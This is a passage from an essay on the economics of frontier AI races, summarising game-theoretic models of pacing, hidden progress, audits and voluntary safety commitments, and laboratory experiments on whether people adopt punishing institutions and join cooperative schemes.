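| Below 0.05 | Yes | No |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.15 | No | Yes |

Between the cut-offs, a firm does best by matching its rival, whether the rival paces or races. In the public goods game, by contrast, a player earns more by keeping the tokens whatever the others do. Both firms are better off if both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. The loss is small, but a firm that is sure its rival will race has no reason to accept it. Companies in this position might need only a credible reason to expect restraint from each other, which a shared scheme could provide even without fines.

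Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms then give up less growth by staying on the threshold. Patience can also favour pacing and never works against it. But firms will not pause if their capabilities are too far past the threshold. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.10, two equally advanced firms would pause for up to about 3.2 years to let safety catch up. If they expected a longer wait, they would race, even though both were following the pacing strategy. Restraint may therefore be easier to arrange before capabilities outrun safety than afterwards.

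Firms in this model lose only their profits in a disaster. In the example, two firms facing a 4% annual risk would race, and both would be right to do so if only their own profits counted, although most of the harm might fall on other people. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about this harm would find pacing easier to sustain.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

So far, each firm could always see its rival's capability. AI companies usually can't, because a model may exist inside a company well before customers use it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay, *L*, between building a model and deploying it. The rival can't see the model until it is deployed, and the model brings no profit or risk before then.

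Suppose both firms have agreed to pace, and one secretly starts racing. For a time *L* the rival sees nothing and goes on pacing. When it finds out, it races as well, but the cheater has built up a lead of (1−*g*)*L* and keeps it. Measured from the moment the faster models reach the market, cheating is worth

$$B(L)=\int_0^L e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta g)s-\Lambda_s}\,ds \;+\; e^{\beta(1-g)L}\int_L^\infty e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta)s-\Lambda_s}\,ds$$

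The first integral is the profit from competing with a rival that is still pacing. The second is the profit after the rival has responded, and the factor in front of it is the lasting benefit of the lead. A longer delay raises the value of cheating, and pacing fails once cheating is worth more than *P*.

With the same illustrative numbers and a hazard of 0.10 a year, pacing is sustainable if rivals learn about cheating within about 5.8 years. With a hazard of 0.06, just above the lower cut-off, they have to learn about it within about one year, because pacing is then barely better than racing.

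Transparency matters only between the two cut-offs. No amount of transparency makes pacing stable below the lower cut-off, and pacing can be stable at or above the upper one however long the delay. Even between the cut-offs, joint racing remains an equilibrium however good the information is, so transparency makes restraint possible but not certain.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, and they suggest an embedded evaluator such as METR as one way to do it. This is a good commercial argument for letting inspectors in, because a company that can't cheat in secret gives its rivals less reason to cheat first. But the evaluator would have to give rivals a prompt and regular measure of how far each company's unreleased models have advanced, so METR's right to publish what it finds at Anthropic would not be enough.

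The assumption that unreleased models carry no risk is doubtful. METR's joint assessment of four companies was about this risk. If internal models are dangerous, a company that races in secret puts its own profits at risk sooner, which probably makes cheating less attractive than the formula implies.

The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* reports the opposite effect, that the danger of disaster rises as teams learn more about each other. The difference probably comes from what teams can do with the information. In the older model, they can use it only to decide how many precautions to skip, and a team that learns of a close rival may skip more. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can also use it to slow down for as long as its rival does. Publishing capabilities without any shared understanding about restraint could therefore make a race worse.

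### The contest for the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks why companies would race even when the danger is large. In Gan's model, three companies pass through a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and customers use the rest. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower company is better prepared when it reaches each dangerous level of capability, but it also spends more time there.

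Company *n*'s payoff is

$$U_n = e^{-H}\,e^{-rT_n}\,(\Pi p_n + B)$$

The first factor is the probability that no company causes a catastrophe, where *H* is the total hazard from all three. The second factor discounts the payoff according to the company's arrival date, $T_n$. In the brackets, *B* is what every company has if there is no catastrophe, Π is a commercial prize worth three times *B*, and $p_n$ is the company's chance of winning that prize. Arriving earlier raises this chance, from 33% when all three companies arrive together to 55% when the company arrives a year before both rivals.

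Gan's inputs are illustrative scenarios, not estimates. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, supplied two of them in a worked example where takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan then assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the contest's reward for speed to produce that share. The 18 months are therefore an assumption, and the model's result is how racing compares with a common rule.

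If one rule limited all three companies to the same share of computing power for capability research, and that share was chosen to maximise their joint payoff, it would drop to 0.06%, close to a halt. Takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. A milder rule that delays arrival by at most a year would stretch takeoff to 30 months and leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

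Two forces separate racing from the common rule. One is the hazard that each company imposes on the others, because a catastrophe at any company destroys the stakes of all three. The other is the contest for the prize. Gan measures both by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a company accepts it:

- Under the common rule, the only cost of delay is discounting, so a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough.
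- A company acting alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Even without a contest, it would need three times as large a reduction, 0.75 points.
- The contest adds another 7.5 points, because a month's delay lowers the company's odds of winning. The total is about 8.3.

These figures measure accumulated hazard, so a one-point change in them is not the same as a one-point change in the probability of catastrophe.

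Removing the contest alone would cut the risk from 75% to 12%. If the contest remained but each company counted all the hazard its own research adds, the risk would be 33%. The two reductions add up to more than the gap between racing and the common rule because the contest and the uncounted hazard strengthen each other. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. This share falls to 44% if the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%.

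#### One company's restraint

If one company alone adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals slow down somewhat, from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Gan reports risks rather than payoffs, but the payoffs follow from the formula. The table gives approximate values as multiples of *B*:

| Situation | Payoff to one company | Payoff to each of the other two |
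|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One company restrains itself | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| All three follow the common rule | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| One company breaks the rule and returns to 50% research | 2.2 | 0.5 |

In this model, a company that restrains itself while its rivals race loses about a fifth of its expected payoff and roughly doubles theirs. Its chance of winning the prize drops to about 1%, and the lower risk doesn't make up for that. A common rule would more than triple everyone's payoff compared with racing, but each company would gain still more by breaking the rule while the others obeyed it. This is the free-riding problem again, so a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold in the model.

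The size of the benefit depends heavily on the assumed danger. In Gan's 25% scenario, the formula implies that a common rule would raise each company's payoff by only about a fifth. The calibration fails below a full-speed risk of about 12%, because companies would then spend more than half their computing power on research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, which is below that threshold. The surveys don't assume a rapid takeoff, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they give some reason to doubt that the calibration applies.

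The number of companies also affects the risk. Two companies racing each other would complete takeoff in about 28 months with a 53% risk, while four or five would take under 15 months with an 81% risk. These figures assume that adding companies doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each new company adds its own hazard, research shares can fall, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. A scheme that leaves out one serious competitor may therefore have much less effect than its membership suggests.

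#### Why audits don't slow the race

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which calls for audits of safety controls but doesn't limit speed. An audited company is still more likely to win the prize if it arrives earlier, and it still bears only part of the hazard, so it has the same reasons for speed and doesn't slow down.

Audits could still reduce risk by making companies put more effort into safety. If audits raised every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk from racing would fall from 75% to about 54%. But companies would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, using all their remaining computing power, because greater safety makes speed less risky for them. Combining the same safety share with a common rule on research would reduce the risk to about 4%.

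This result follows largely from how Gan set up the model. Companies choose their research share once and can't react to what an auditor finds at a rival. The auditor also can't hold back a dangerous AI system, a power that would limit speed in practice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an auditor that reported each company's progress could make pacing stable without setting any limit itself. The Accord promises neither an auditor that can hold back dangerous systems nor one that reports companies' progress.

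Gan also considers an extreme form of openness, in which every company immediately publishes all its capability findings. Nobody can get ahead because they all work from the same frontier. Each company's research advances every company equally, so each takes into account all of the hazard its work adds. The companies slow to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to. Gan acknowledges that real open-source releases come late, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Publishing findings also gives away far more than telling rivals how capable a model is.

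### Commitments that companies can refuse

A group led by The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, studied the question with evolutionary game theory. Companies in its models copy strategies that have earned others more, rather than calculating the best one, and the researchers work out which strategies become common in a population of 100. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) set up the basic model of the race.

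Two companies must complete several development steps. In each step, a company can be safe, which costs *c* and moves it at speed 1, or unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed, *s*. The companies divide a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, the values Han's group uses in its main examples, one step gives each company the following payoff.

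| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | −*c* + *b*/2 = 1 | −*c* + *b*/(*s*+1) = 0.6 |
| Unsafe | *sb*/(*s*+1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

The first company to finish also wins a large prize, and companies that finish together share it. A company that was unsafe throughout loses everything with probability $p_r$. In the examples, the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 steps at safe speed. If $p_r$ is 0.6, the average payoffs per step, now including the prize and the risk, are:

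| | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Two companies do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe. But a company that meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often gets an average payoff of about 46 if it is unsafe and 26 if it is safe, so unsafe behaviour spreads.

This conflict exists only at intermediate risk. When the prize is large, that means a risk between $p_r = 1-1/s$ and $p_r = 1-1/(3s)$, or 0.33 to 0.78 in the example. Above this range, companies choose safety because of the risk alone. Below it, two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones; at a risk of 0.2, for instance, they earn 62 each instead of 51.

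A regulator that penalises every unsafe company can do harm when the risk is low. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that punishment could suppress risk-taking that would have left the companies better off. Punishment in their model means slowing a rival down, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to collaborate with it. Since nobody knows the risk of a new technology in advance, a regulator can't easily limit penalties to the cases where they help.

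Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose letting companies choose whether to expose themselves to penalties. Before a race, each company can offer to be safe. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and anyone who then breaks it faces a penalty. A company that refuses can be unsafe without punishment. The population can contain five strategies:

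- Commit and comply, without punishing violators.
- Commit, comply and punish violators.
- Commit and then cheat.
- Refuse to commit, but be safe anyway.
- Refuse to commit and be unsafe.

Companies that follow either of the first two strategies cut corners when a rival refuses to commit, which makes commitment attractive. At a risk of 0.6, two companies that commit and comply earn 51 each, less any cost of committing. A company that refuses earns 31, because its rivals cut corners too. At a risk of 0.2, refusing earns a company 62 rather than 51, so companies take the risk openly and nobody punishes them.

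The penalty slows companies that commit and then cheat, in the main examples from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5. A rival that imposes the penalty also slows itself. It still outpaces the cheater if its speed falls only from 1 to 0.7, but if its speed falls to zero, punishing is ruinous and some cheaters survive in the population. Han and colleagues also modelled an outside institution that imposes the penalty without slowing the compliant company, and found a similar pattern.

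Voluntary commitment works better than blanket punishment in two situations. When the risk is low and punishment is severe but takes little to impose, blanket punishment stops profitable risk-taking that voluntary commitment would permit. When the risk is intermediate and punishment is inefficient, voluntary commitment reduces unsafe behaviour more, because companies that refuse to commit lose the benefit of safe partners. When the risk is high, companies act safely under both systems.

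The case against blanket regulation depends on whose payoffs the model includes. Social welfare is defined as the average payoff of the racing companies, and in the main version a disaster hurts only the company that took the risk. Han's group reports that the basic pattern persists when the racing companies share the damage, but that version still leaves out harm to everyone else. If a disaster at an unsafe company could kill members of the public, a regulator would have good reason to restrain companies even when both companies preferred to take the risk.

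The threat to cut corners whenever a competitor refuses to commit makes commitment attractive, but a company that cares about safety would find that threat awkward to carry out. With only a handful of leading AI companies, one refusal could spread unsafe behaviour through most of the industry.

### What companies must see, and who enforces

Restraint can be profitable in all three models, but each requires a different kind of information and a different way of dealing with a company that abandons restraint.

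| Model | What companies need to know | What keeps them restrained |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | How capable each rival's models are | Rivals speed up in response |
| Gan | How much computing power each rival spends on capability research | A common rule, which the model treats as binding |
| Han and colleagues | Who has committed, and who has broken a commitment | Rivals or an institution slow down violators |

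None of the models includes an inspector who makes mistakes, charges a fee or depends on the company being inspected. These omissions matter most for Gan's common rule. An inspector would have to separate capability research from safety research and customer service, all of which use the same chips. At a permitted share of 0.06%, even a small amount of mislabelled work would break the rule. Capability may be easier to check, since an evaluator can test a model directly, but the evaluator has to know the model exists.

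Most of the oversight that AI companies had accepted by December 2026 assessed whether their AI models were dangerous and whether their safety controls worked. This is closest to the information in Han's model, but without the penalties. An evaluator with access to unreleased AI models could also supply the information about progress that firms need in Fudenberg and Koh's model, if several companies let it report their progress on the same terms.

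This kind of enforcement needs no regulator, because once a rival cheats, it is in the honest firm's own interest to respond by racing. But racing exposes both firms and the public to the same disaster. A company that had slowed down because it feared a catastrophe might hesitate to race in response, and a rival that expected it to hesitate would have less reason to keep the agreement.

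## Do people choose rules that can punish them?

Racing is a dangerous way to punish a rival for breaking an agreement. Companies could agree on penalties in advance instead, but each would have to accept a rule that might cost it money. Economists have tested whether people accept such rules in experiments where players choose an institution, a set of rules such as fines, before they play. Unlike in many real schemes, the rules in the experiments described here cover everyone who shares the benefits of cooperation, so nobody can stay outside and free ride on the members.

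### Moving to the group with penalties

*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes an experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach first published in 2006. The 84 participants played in sessions of 12 people for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose one of two groups. In both groups, each player had 20 tokens for a public goods game with the other members, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6. In one group, players could then reward or punish each other. A token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target, and a token spent on a reward gave the recipient one. The other group had no sanctions. After each round, all 12 players saw what everyone in both groups had contributed and earned, without names.

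In the first round, 37% of players chose the group with sanctions. They contributed 64% of their tokens on average, compared with 37% in the other group, but they earned less (38 tokens against 44) because they spent so much on punishing each other. Free riders in the group with sanctions earned 30 tokens, when they could have earned 50 in the group without them. Anyone who copied the most successful players would have joined the group without sanctions and contributed little, and more players did this in the second round.

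The earnings gap soon reversed. In the group without sanctions, contributions fell, and the free riders' income fell with them. In the other group, a small core of players, only 13% of all participants, had contributed heavily and punished low contributors from the start. Under their pressure contributions rose, and less punishment was needed. From the fifth round on, a high contributor in the group with sanctions earned more than a free rider outside it. Players could see this and moved. By the last round, 93% had chosen the group with sanctions and were contributing 97% of their tokens, while the few players outside contributed nothing.

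Some of the first-round gap in contributions arose because cooperative people were more likely to choose sanctions. But people also changed their behavior when they switched groups. Of the players who moved to the group with sanctions, 80% raised their contributions from one round to the next, and 27% went from contributing nothing to contributing everything. Most players who moved the other way cut their contributions. In their first round after moving, 63% of newcomers to the group with sanctions punished others, although they could have earned slightly more by leaving this to other members.

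Gürdal and colleagues later compared German and Turkish students in a version with punishment but no rewards. Dannenberg and Gallier report that nearly everyone in both samples eventually moved to the group with punishment. In another version, Gürerk showed some players the results of earlier sessions before they started. In the first round, 54% of these players chose punishment, compared with 31% of those who had not seen the results. Some of the initial reluctance therefore came from not knowing how well the rule would work.

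Rewards were more popular than punishment at first, but less effective. When players could choose between the standard game and a group with rewards only, about 80% chose the rewards group throughout, but they contributed only 52% of their tokens on average. Gürerk suggests that players mostly rewarded people who were already cooperating, which gave free riders little reason to change.

### Agreeing on what to expect

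Punishment is expensive when people have different ideas of what they owe each other. Fehr and Williams (2018), in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, let players agree on this first. As Dannenberg and Gallier describe the experiment, players could move every round between four groups:

- The first had no punishment.
- The second had peer punishment, in which players pay to reduce each other's earnings.
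- The third had peer punishment too, but its members first said how much everyone should contribute and saw the average answer.
- The fourth also began with this exchange of expectations, and its members elected one player to do the punishing.

When players first chose a group, about two-thirds joined one of the two that discussed expectations, and they contributed about 90% of their tokens. The remaining third chose the group without punishment and contributed about 20%. Within a few rounds that group was almost empty. Hardly anyone ever chose peer punishment without discussion of expectations. The two groups that discussed expectations earned more than the group without punishment from the start, because their members rarely had to punish anyone.

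The players in this experiment avoided the costly early rounds that Gürerk's players went through, which is a good reason to settle what a rule requires before deciding how to enforce it. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would do something similar if it defined what the companies' existing safety commitments mean in practice. Its job would be harder, though, because a safety commitment is more difficult to express than a number of tokens.

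### Voting against a rule that would help

*The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2016) found that people often reject a beneficial rule if it has an obvious cost. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Groups of six voted on a charge that would reduce everyone's payoff but reduce defectors' payoffs more. Participants then played the game in pairs with the other members of their group.

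Suppose that the charge is 1 for a cooperator and 4 for a defector. With illustrative numbers, a player's payoffs are:

| What the two players do | Payoff without the charge | Payoff with the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10 | 9 |
| The player cooperates, the partner defects | 3 | 2 |
| The player defects, the partner cooperates | 12 | 8 |
| Both defect | 5 | 1 |

Without the charge, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does, so two selfish players end up with 5 each. With the charge, players always earn more by cooperating, so they end up with 9 each. But the charge lowers the payoff in every row, so a voter who assumes that everyone will behave as before will see only a loss.

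Only 46% of players voted for the charge. In groups that adopted it, between 94% and 98% of players cooperated, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 15% to 36% in groups that did not. The groups with the charge also earned more. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster conclude that players voted against the charge because they underestimated how much it would change other people's behaviour. As groups gained experience by voting again every round, the share that adopted the charge rose from 55% to 90%.

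An AI company deciding whether to accept a shared auditor could make the same mistake. It can estimate what an audit would cost, but it has to guess how much more careful its rivals would become.

Better design can win over some of these voters. In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026), participants voted on whether to replace an inefficient arrangement with a reform that would leave them better off. Only 27.5% supported a reform resembling a tax on harmful behaviour. Support rose to 41.7% when the researchers added "priority" incentives, which affect payoffs only in situations that no longer arise once everyone has adjusted to the reform. A reform based on these incentives alone got 70% support. Most of the increase came from participants who had misjudged how the reform would work.

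### Votes against punishment

People may also reject punishment because it has made them poorer. In *Endogenous choice of institutional punishment mechanisms to promote social cooperation*, Botelho, Harrison and colleagues (2021) tested this with 180 students in Florida. The students played a public goods game in pairs, with a new partner each round. They played ten rounds with peer punishment and ten without, in varying order, and then voted on which version to play in a final round with stakes ten times as high.

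Punishment raised average contributions from 5.5 to 7.4 tokens out of 20, but 78% of students voted against it, and it won a majority in only one of the 13 sessions. Students' own earnings best predicted their votes. Those who had earned more without punishment were 64 percentage points more likely to vote against it, while their partners' contributions made no measurable difference.

Botelho and colleagues also recalculated earnings in two influential sets of experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. Punishment raised contributions in those experiments, but it lowered players' total earnings by between 12.5% and 17%, because the cost of punishing outweighed the gain from higher contributions.

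Money doesn't explain every vote, however. In four of the 13 Florida sessions, average earnings were higher with punishment than without it. Support for punishment in those four ranged from 33% to 60%, well above most of the others, but only one session had a majority in favor. Some students may have disliked that earnings varied more with punishment, an explanation Botelho and colleagues suggest for two of the sessions.

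Sutter, Haigner and Kocher, in *Choosing the Stick or the Carrot*, asked groups of four to choose between the standard game, a version with rewards and a version with punishment. The groups had to agree unanimously, and they chose before they had played any of the versions. When rewards and punishments were weak relative to their cost, the choices were almost the reverse of the results:

| Version | Share of groups choosing it | Average contribution |
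|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 62% | 27% |
| Rewards | 25% | 43% |
| Punishment | 13% | 81% |

Versions with higher average contributions also had higher average earnings, so players earned the most in the least popular version. When the experimenters made both rewards and punishments stronger, 85% of groups chose rewards and none chose punishment. This choice was easier to defend, because each token spent on a reward gave the recipient three, so rewarding each other raised the group's total earnings.

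### Why the results differ

The experiments by Gürerk and by Botelho and colleagues are less contradictory than they look. Punishment was unpopular at first in Gürerk's experiment too. Only 37% of players initially chose sanctions, so a majority vote would have rejected them and nobody would have seen their effects. Because players could move between groups, this minority could start without persuading anyone else, and its later success attracted the rest.

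Botelho's students had no such opportunity. They voted once, for a single further round, so they could not earn back in later rounds what they spent on punishment. They had enough experience with punishment, but much of it had been bad, and 63% had earned more without it. They also played in pairs with changing partners, so when a student improved a free rider's behaviour by punishing them, somebody else usually benefited.

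People who can't move may still adopt penalties if they can vote repeatedly. In an experiment by Ertan, Page and Putterman, groups voted several times on whom their members could punish. At first, between 50% and 65% of groups banned all punishment. By the end, between 85% and 90% allowed members to punish people who had contributed less than average. Unlike Botelho's students, these voters could write protection for high contributors into the rule.

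Cobo-Reyes, Katz and Meraglia, in *Endogenous Sanctioning Institutions and Migration Patterns*, directly compared moving with voting. Ten players started in two groups of five, and each player earned more from the pot in their original group. One group had penalties, and each of its members paid a fee of 15 tokens per round and a fine of 80% of any tokens they kept. If all five original members stayed in that group, a token paid into the pot returned 0.45 tokens to the player who contributed it, while a token kept was worth only 0.2 after the fine. Each player finished with 97.5 tokens after the fee if all five contributed their 50 tokens, compared with 50 if all five kept their tokens in a group without penalties.

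When players could only move between groups, about three-quarters of them had chosen the group with penalties by the end. When each group could also vote on its rules every five rounds, fewer people moved, and 62% of players were voting for penalties by the end. Players adopted penalties more slowly with voting, but they could improve the group they preferred instead of leaving it, and earnings were more equal between the two groups.

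A fixed cost makes adoption harder even after repeated votes. In an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, groups of five could adopt a rule that made full cooperation stable. When the rule was free, about half the groups adopted it at first, and every group did from the second vote on. When it had a fixed cost, no group adopted it at first and only half ever did, although the groups that adopted it earned more.

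People are also less willing to accept a penalty that is too small to work. Tyran and Feld found that 75% of players voted for a fine large enough to make free riding unprofitable, but only 50% voted for a smaller one. This is a reason not to propose a weak scheme just because it seems easier to accept. A weak penalty still costs something, and players who comply can end up worse off than those who don't.

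### Does choosing a rule make it work better?

Suppose that several companies accept a common auditor and then behave more carefully than companies that refused. Dannenberg and Gallier distinguish four effects that could explain the difference:

- The institution effect is the change that the rule itself causes, and it would appear even if someone had imposed the rule.
- The selection effect arises because people who choose the rule were already more cooperative.
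- The information effect arises because a vote tells players what the others want, so they can better predict what the others will do.
- The democracy effect comes from taking part in the decision, which may make people feel more like members of a group.

*Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) separated these effects with a lottery. Groups of four voted on whether to fine any player who defected while their partner cooperated. The fine made mutual cooperation stable if players expected it, but mutual defection remained stable too. After the vote, a computer randomly either followed the result or chose the rule itself. The researchers could then compare people who had voted the same way and played under the same rule, but differed in whether their group or the computer had chosen it.

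In the first round after the vote, 72% of players cooperated if their group had chosen the fine, 50% if the computer had imposed it, and 18% if their group had rejected it. The gap between the groups that chose the fine and those that rejected it was 54 percentage points. The institution effect accounts for about 36 of those points (66%), the democracy effect for about 14, and the selection effect for about 4. The information effect was negligible.

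*The Democracy Effect*, a later paper, reanalysed these data with a different way of removing selection and confirmed the original finding. It found no such effect in a second experiment, where participants' pay for a task did not depend on anyone else's effort. Perhaps choosing a rule together matters mainly when people also need each other's cooperation, but one experiment is too little to establish this.

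In three other studies that Dannenberg and Gallier review, the democracy effect was between 13% and 40% of the gap. The highest figure is from a study in China by Vollan and colleagues, where the effect came from groups that voted the rule down and then contributed less, rather than from groups that adopted it and contributed more.

The effect of letting people choose a rule seems to depend on how strong the rule is. When Tyran and Feld's players faced a fine large enough to deter free riding, they contributed 96% of their tokens if they had chosen it and 93% if the experimenters had imposed it. In an earlier experiment by Feld and Tyran, the fine was too small to deter free riding, and players contributed 71% if they had chosen it and 38% if they had not. But other studies of weak rules, including the one in China and two with German students, found little or no difference.

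The oversight that AI companies had accepted by December 2026 carried no penalty except bad publicity, so it was closer to the weak rules. If the laboratory results apply to companies at all, voluntary adoption would help a scheme like this more than one with heavy fines.

Letting players choose a rule may help less when the rule requires more of some players than of others. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann tested minimum contributions that were high for some members of a group and low for others. When the group had voted for these minimums, the players with the higher ones contributed no more than the self-interested level. When the experimenters imposed the same minimums, those players' contributions were about a quarter of the way from the self-interested level to the level best for the group.

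### Groups that refuse

Dannenberg and Gallier pooled the results of many of these experiments. The table separates experiments in which each player picked a group from those in which a group voted on a rule for all its members. Only about half of the voting experiments let groups choose again, so the later figures for voting experiments come from fewer studies.

| | Each player picks a group | The whole group votes |
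|---|---|---|
| Share adopting the institution at first | 45% | 48% |
| Share adopting it at the end | 84% | 66% |
| Cooperation with and without it at first | 67% and 31% | 70% and 41% |
| Cooperation with and without it at the end | 82% and 10% | 64% and 16% |

Adoption rises with experience under both arrangements, and cooperation collapses among those who keep refusing. The gaps in cooperation between adopters and refusers overstate what the rules achieve, because part of each gap is the selection effect. The gaps also can't establish whether letting people choose is better, since a fair comparison has to include the groups that refuse as well as those that accept.

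A group that votes down a rule may end up worse off than if nobody had proposed one. Tyran and Feld's players contributed 30% of their tokens when they had no chance to adopt a fine, but only 15% after their group voted against a fine that would have deterred free riding. Dannenberg and Gallier found lower cooperation after a group rejected a rule in 12 of 20 such comparisons, and little difference in the other eight.

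Even a popular rule can lose its advantage if some groups refuse it. In Andreoni and Gee's experiment, 85% of groups paid for a rule that punished the lowest contributor. These groups contributed 95% of their tokens, compared with 91% in groups on which the experimenters imposed the rule. The 15% of groups that refused the rule contributed less than the 68% or so needed to bring the overall average up to 91%, so average contributions were lower when groups had a choice.

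Letting people choose produced clearly more cooperation in two of 17 such comparisons, slightly more or about the same in six, and less in nine. Dannenberg and Gallier therefore recommend leaving the choice to the players only when most are likely to accept the rule. They are confident that people will solve the problem themselves if they can choose repeatedly and the rule is not too expensive and removes everyone's incentive to free ride. If a rule is costly, hard to reverse and leaves some free riding unpunished, they think a regulator with the power to enforce it may be better placed to decide.

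## Who joins when outsiders benefit too?

In the experiments on choosing rules, people who rejected penalties also missed out on the cooperation that penalties produced. A company that stays out of shared oversight may miss out on much less, because the members' precautions protect it too if they make an AI disaster less likely. It can also use the time and computing power it saves by staying out to develop its next model.

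Whether outsiders benefit makes a large difference to how many people join. When players shared benefits only with the group they had picked, most of them eventually chose an institution. Dannenberg and Gallier also pooled experiments in which outsiders benefited, and found that 51% of players chose the institution at first and 49% at the end.

### Why the fourth player stays out

In the earlier four-player game, each player has 20 tokens, and every token contributed returns 0.4 to each of the four. Suppose players can join a scheme that costs nothing to run and binds each member to contribute all 20 tokens, while outsiders keep theirs. If *s* players join, each member earns 0.4 × 20 × *s*, or 8*s*, and each outsider earns 20 + 8*s*.

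| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 4 | 32 | – |

A scheme with only one or two members would leave them worse off than no scheme, so it needs at least three. If one of the three left, the other two would earn only 16 each by continuing, so they would give up and everyone would earn 20. Each of the three therefore stays and earns 24, even though the outsider earns 44.

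A scheme with all four members is less secure. A player who leaves can expect the other three to carry on, because they would each still earn 24 tokens, more than the 20 they would earn without a scheme. The player who left would then earn 44 tokens instead of 32. An outsider who joined a scheme of three would lose the same 12 tokens, so selfish players should end up with three members and one free rider.

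A minimum participation threshold can remove the incentive to stay out. If the scheme takes effect only when all four players join, a player who stays out gets 20 instead of 44, which is less than the 32 from joining. But this works only if players believe the threshold will be enforced. Once one player has refused, the other three would gain by waiving the threshold, so a player who expects them to do that will refuse.

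Economists first used this kind of reasoning to study cartels, asking when no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Scott Barrett applied it to environmental treaties, which must be self-enforcing because no outside authority can make countries keep them. Barrett (1994) analysed two models and concluded that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource.

The four-player game helps to explain this pessimism. The smallest worthwhile membership depends on the return from each token, not on the number of players. If 100 players each received 0.4 tokens for every token contributed, three members would still be enough, and the other 97 could free ride. Players are most tempted to stay out when the others can do well enough without them, so a lower return makes full membership easier to sustain. With four players and a return of 0.3 tokens, three members would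 earn only 18 tokens each, so the scheme would need all four, and nobody could leave without ending it.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement. But "small" can mean fewer than three countries or as many as 200, depending on the problem. So even though only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, they won't necessarily all join. They also can't calculate the smallest worthwhile membership, as players in a game-theoretic model can, because nobody knows at what level of capability the danger begins.

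### Players who veto incomplete schemes

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested the theory in Amsterdam. They used the same four-player game, except that running the scheme cost 2 tokens, which its members shared. Each round had three stages:

1. Players said whether they were willing to join.
2. Those who were willing learned how many of them there were, and each then accepted or rejected the scheme. One rejection was enough to stop it.
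3. Everyone contributed to the pot. Members had to pay in all their tokens, and outsiders could pay what they liked.

The same four people played together for 20 rounds. For players who care only about their own earnings, the theory's most precise prediction was that exactly three would join the scheme. In another version, where each token returned 0.65 to every player, the prediction was exactly two.

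At least one player was willing to join in almost every round. In those rounds, a scheme took effect 43% of the time with the lower return and 61% with the higher one. Most of these schemes included all four players (83% with the lower return and 68% with the higher one), whereas the theory predicted partial membership.

Incomplete schemes were rare because players vetoed them. With the lower return, a scheme that three players were willing to join took effect only 23% of the time. When all four were willing, it took effect 69% of the time, rising to 94% in the last five rounds. On average, volunteers put the chance that all four would volunteer at about 65%, so they had not been hoping for a scheme of three.

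Players were less hostile to free riders than the 23% suggests, since one objector could block a scheme that the other two wanted. If the three players decided independently, each would have accepted about 61% of the time.

Still, players earned less by vetoing. Three members would have earned 23.3 tokens each after costs, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the vetoes to fairness, since the outsider would have earned 44 tokens and many people dislike earning less than others. In their model, a player rejects the scheme if being one token behind the average of the other three feels at least as bad as losing about half a token. A higher return means players give up much more by rejecting, so only someone with a far stronger dislike of inequality would reject. Players did accept incomplete schemes more often when the return was higher.

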